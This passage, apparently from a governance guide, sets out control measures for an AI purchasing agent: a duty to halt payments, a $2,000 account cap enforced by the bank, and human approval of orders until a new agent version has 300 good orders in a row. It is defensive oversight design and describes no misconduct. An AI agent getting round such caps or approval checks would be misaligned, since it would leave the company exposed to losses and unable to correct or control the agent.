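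The duty to stop also takes effect only after someone notices a problem. If an intruder bypasses the payment service just after the daily comparison, the payments can continue for a day. The company can limit the damage by keeping no more than $2,000 in the agent's account, with no overdraft and no automatic refills. This second limit relies only on the bank, so even if every assumption about the payment service is false, the company can lose at most $2,000 from that account before a person adds money.

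Stopping is safe here because the company can manage without new orders for a while. The agent can still reply to suppliers after purchasing stops, so the duty to answer them within ten days still applies. An operator that can't stop safely, such as a power company, would have to name a proven backup in item 6 instead.

The choice of suppliers needs a separate clause with a statistical standard. For example, the clause could require a person to approve every order from a new version of the agent until 300 of its proposed orders in a row have gone to suppliers who delivered. By the rule of three, this bounds the version's failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, as long as its orders and the market stay similar. After that, the agent may order without approval until a continuing test raises an alarm. Every retraining restarts the count. If the agent places 50 orders a week, each trial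 takes at least six weeks, so a company that retrains every week would never finish one and would need a person to approve every order.
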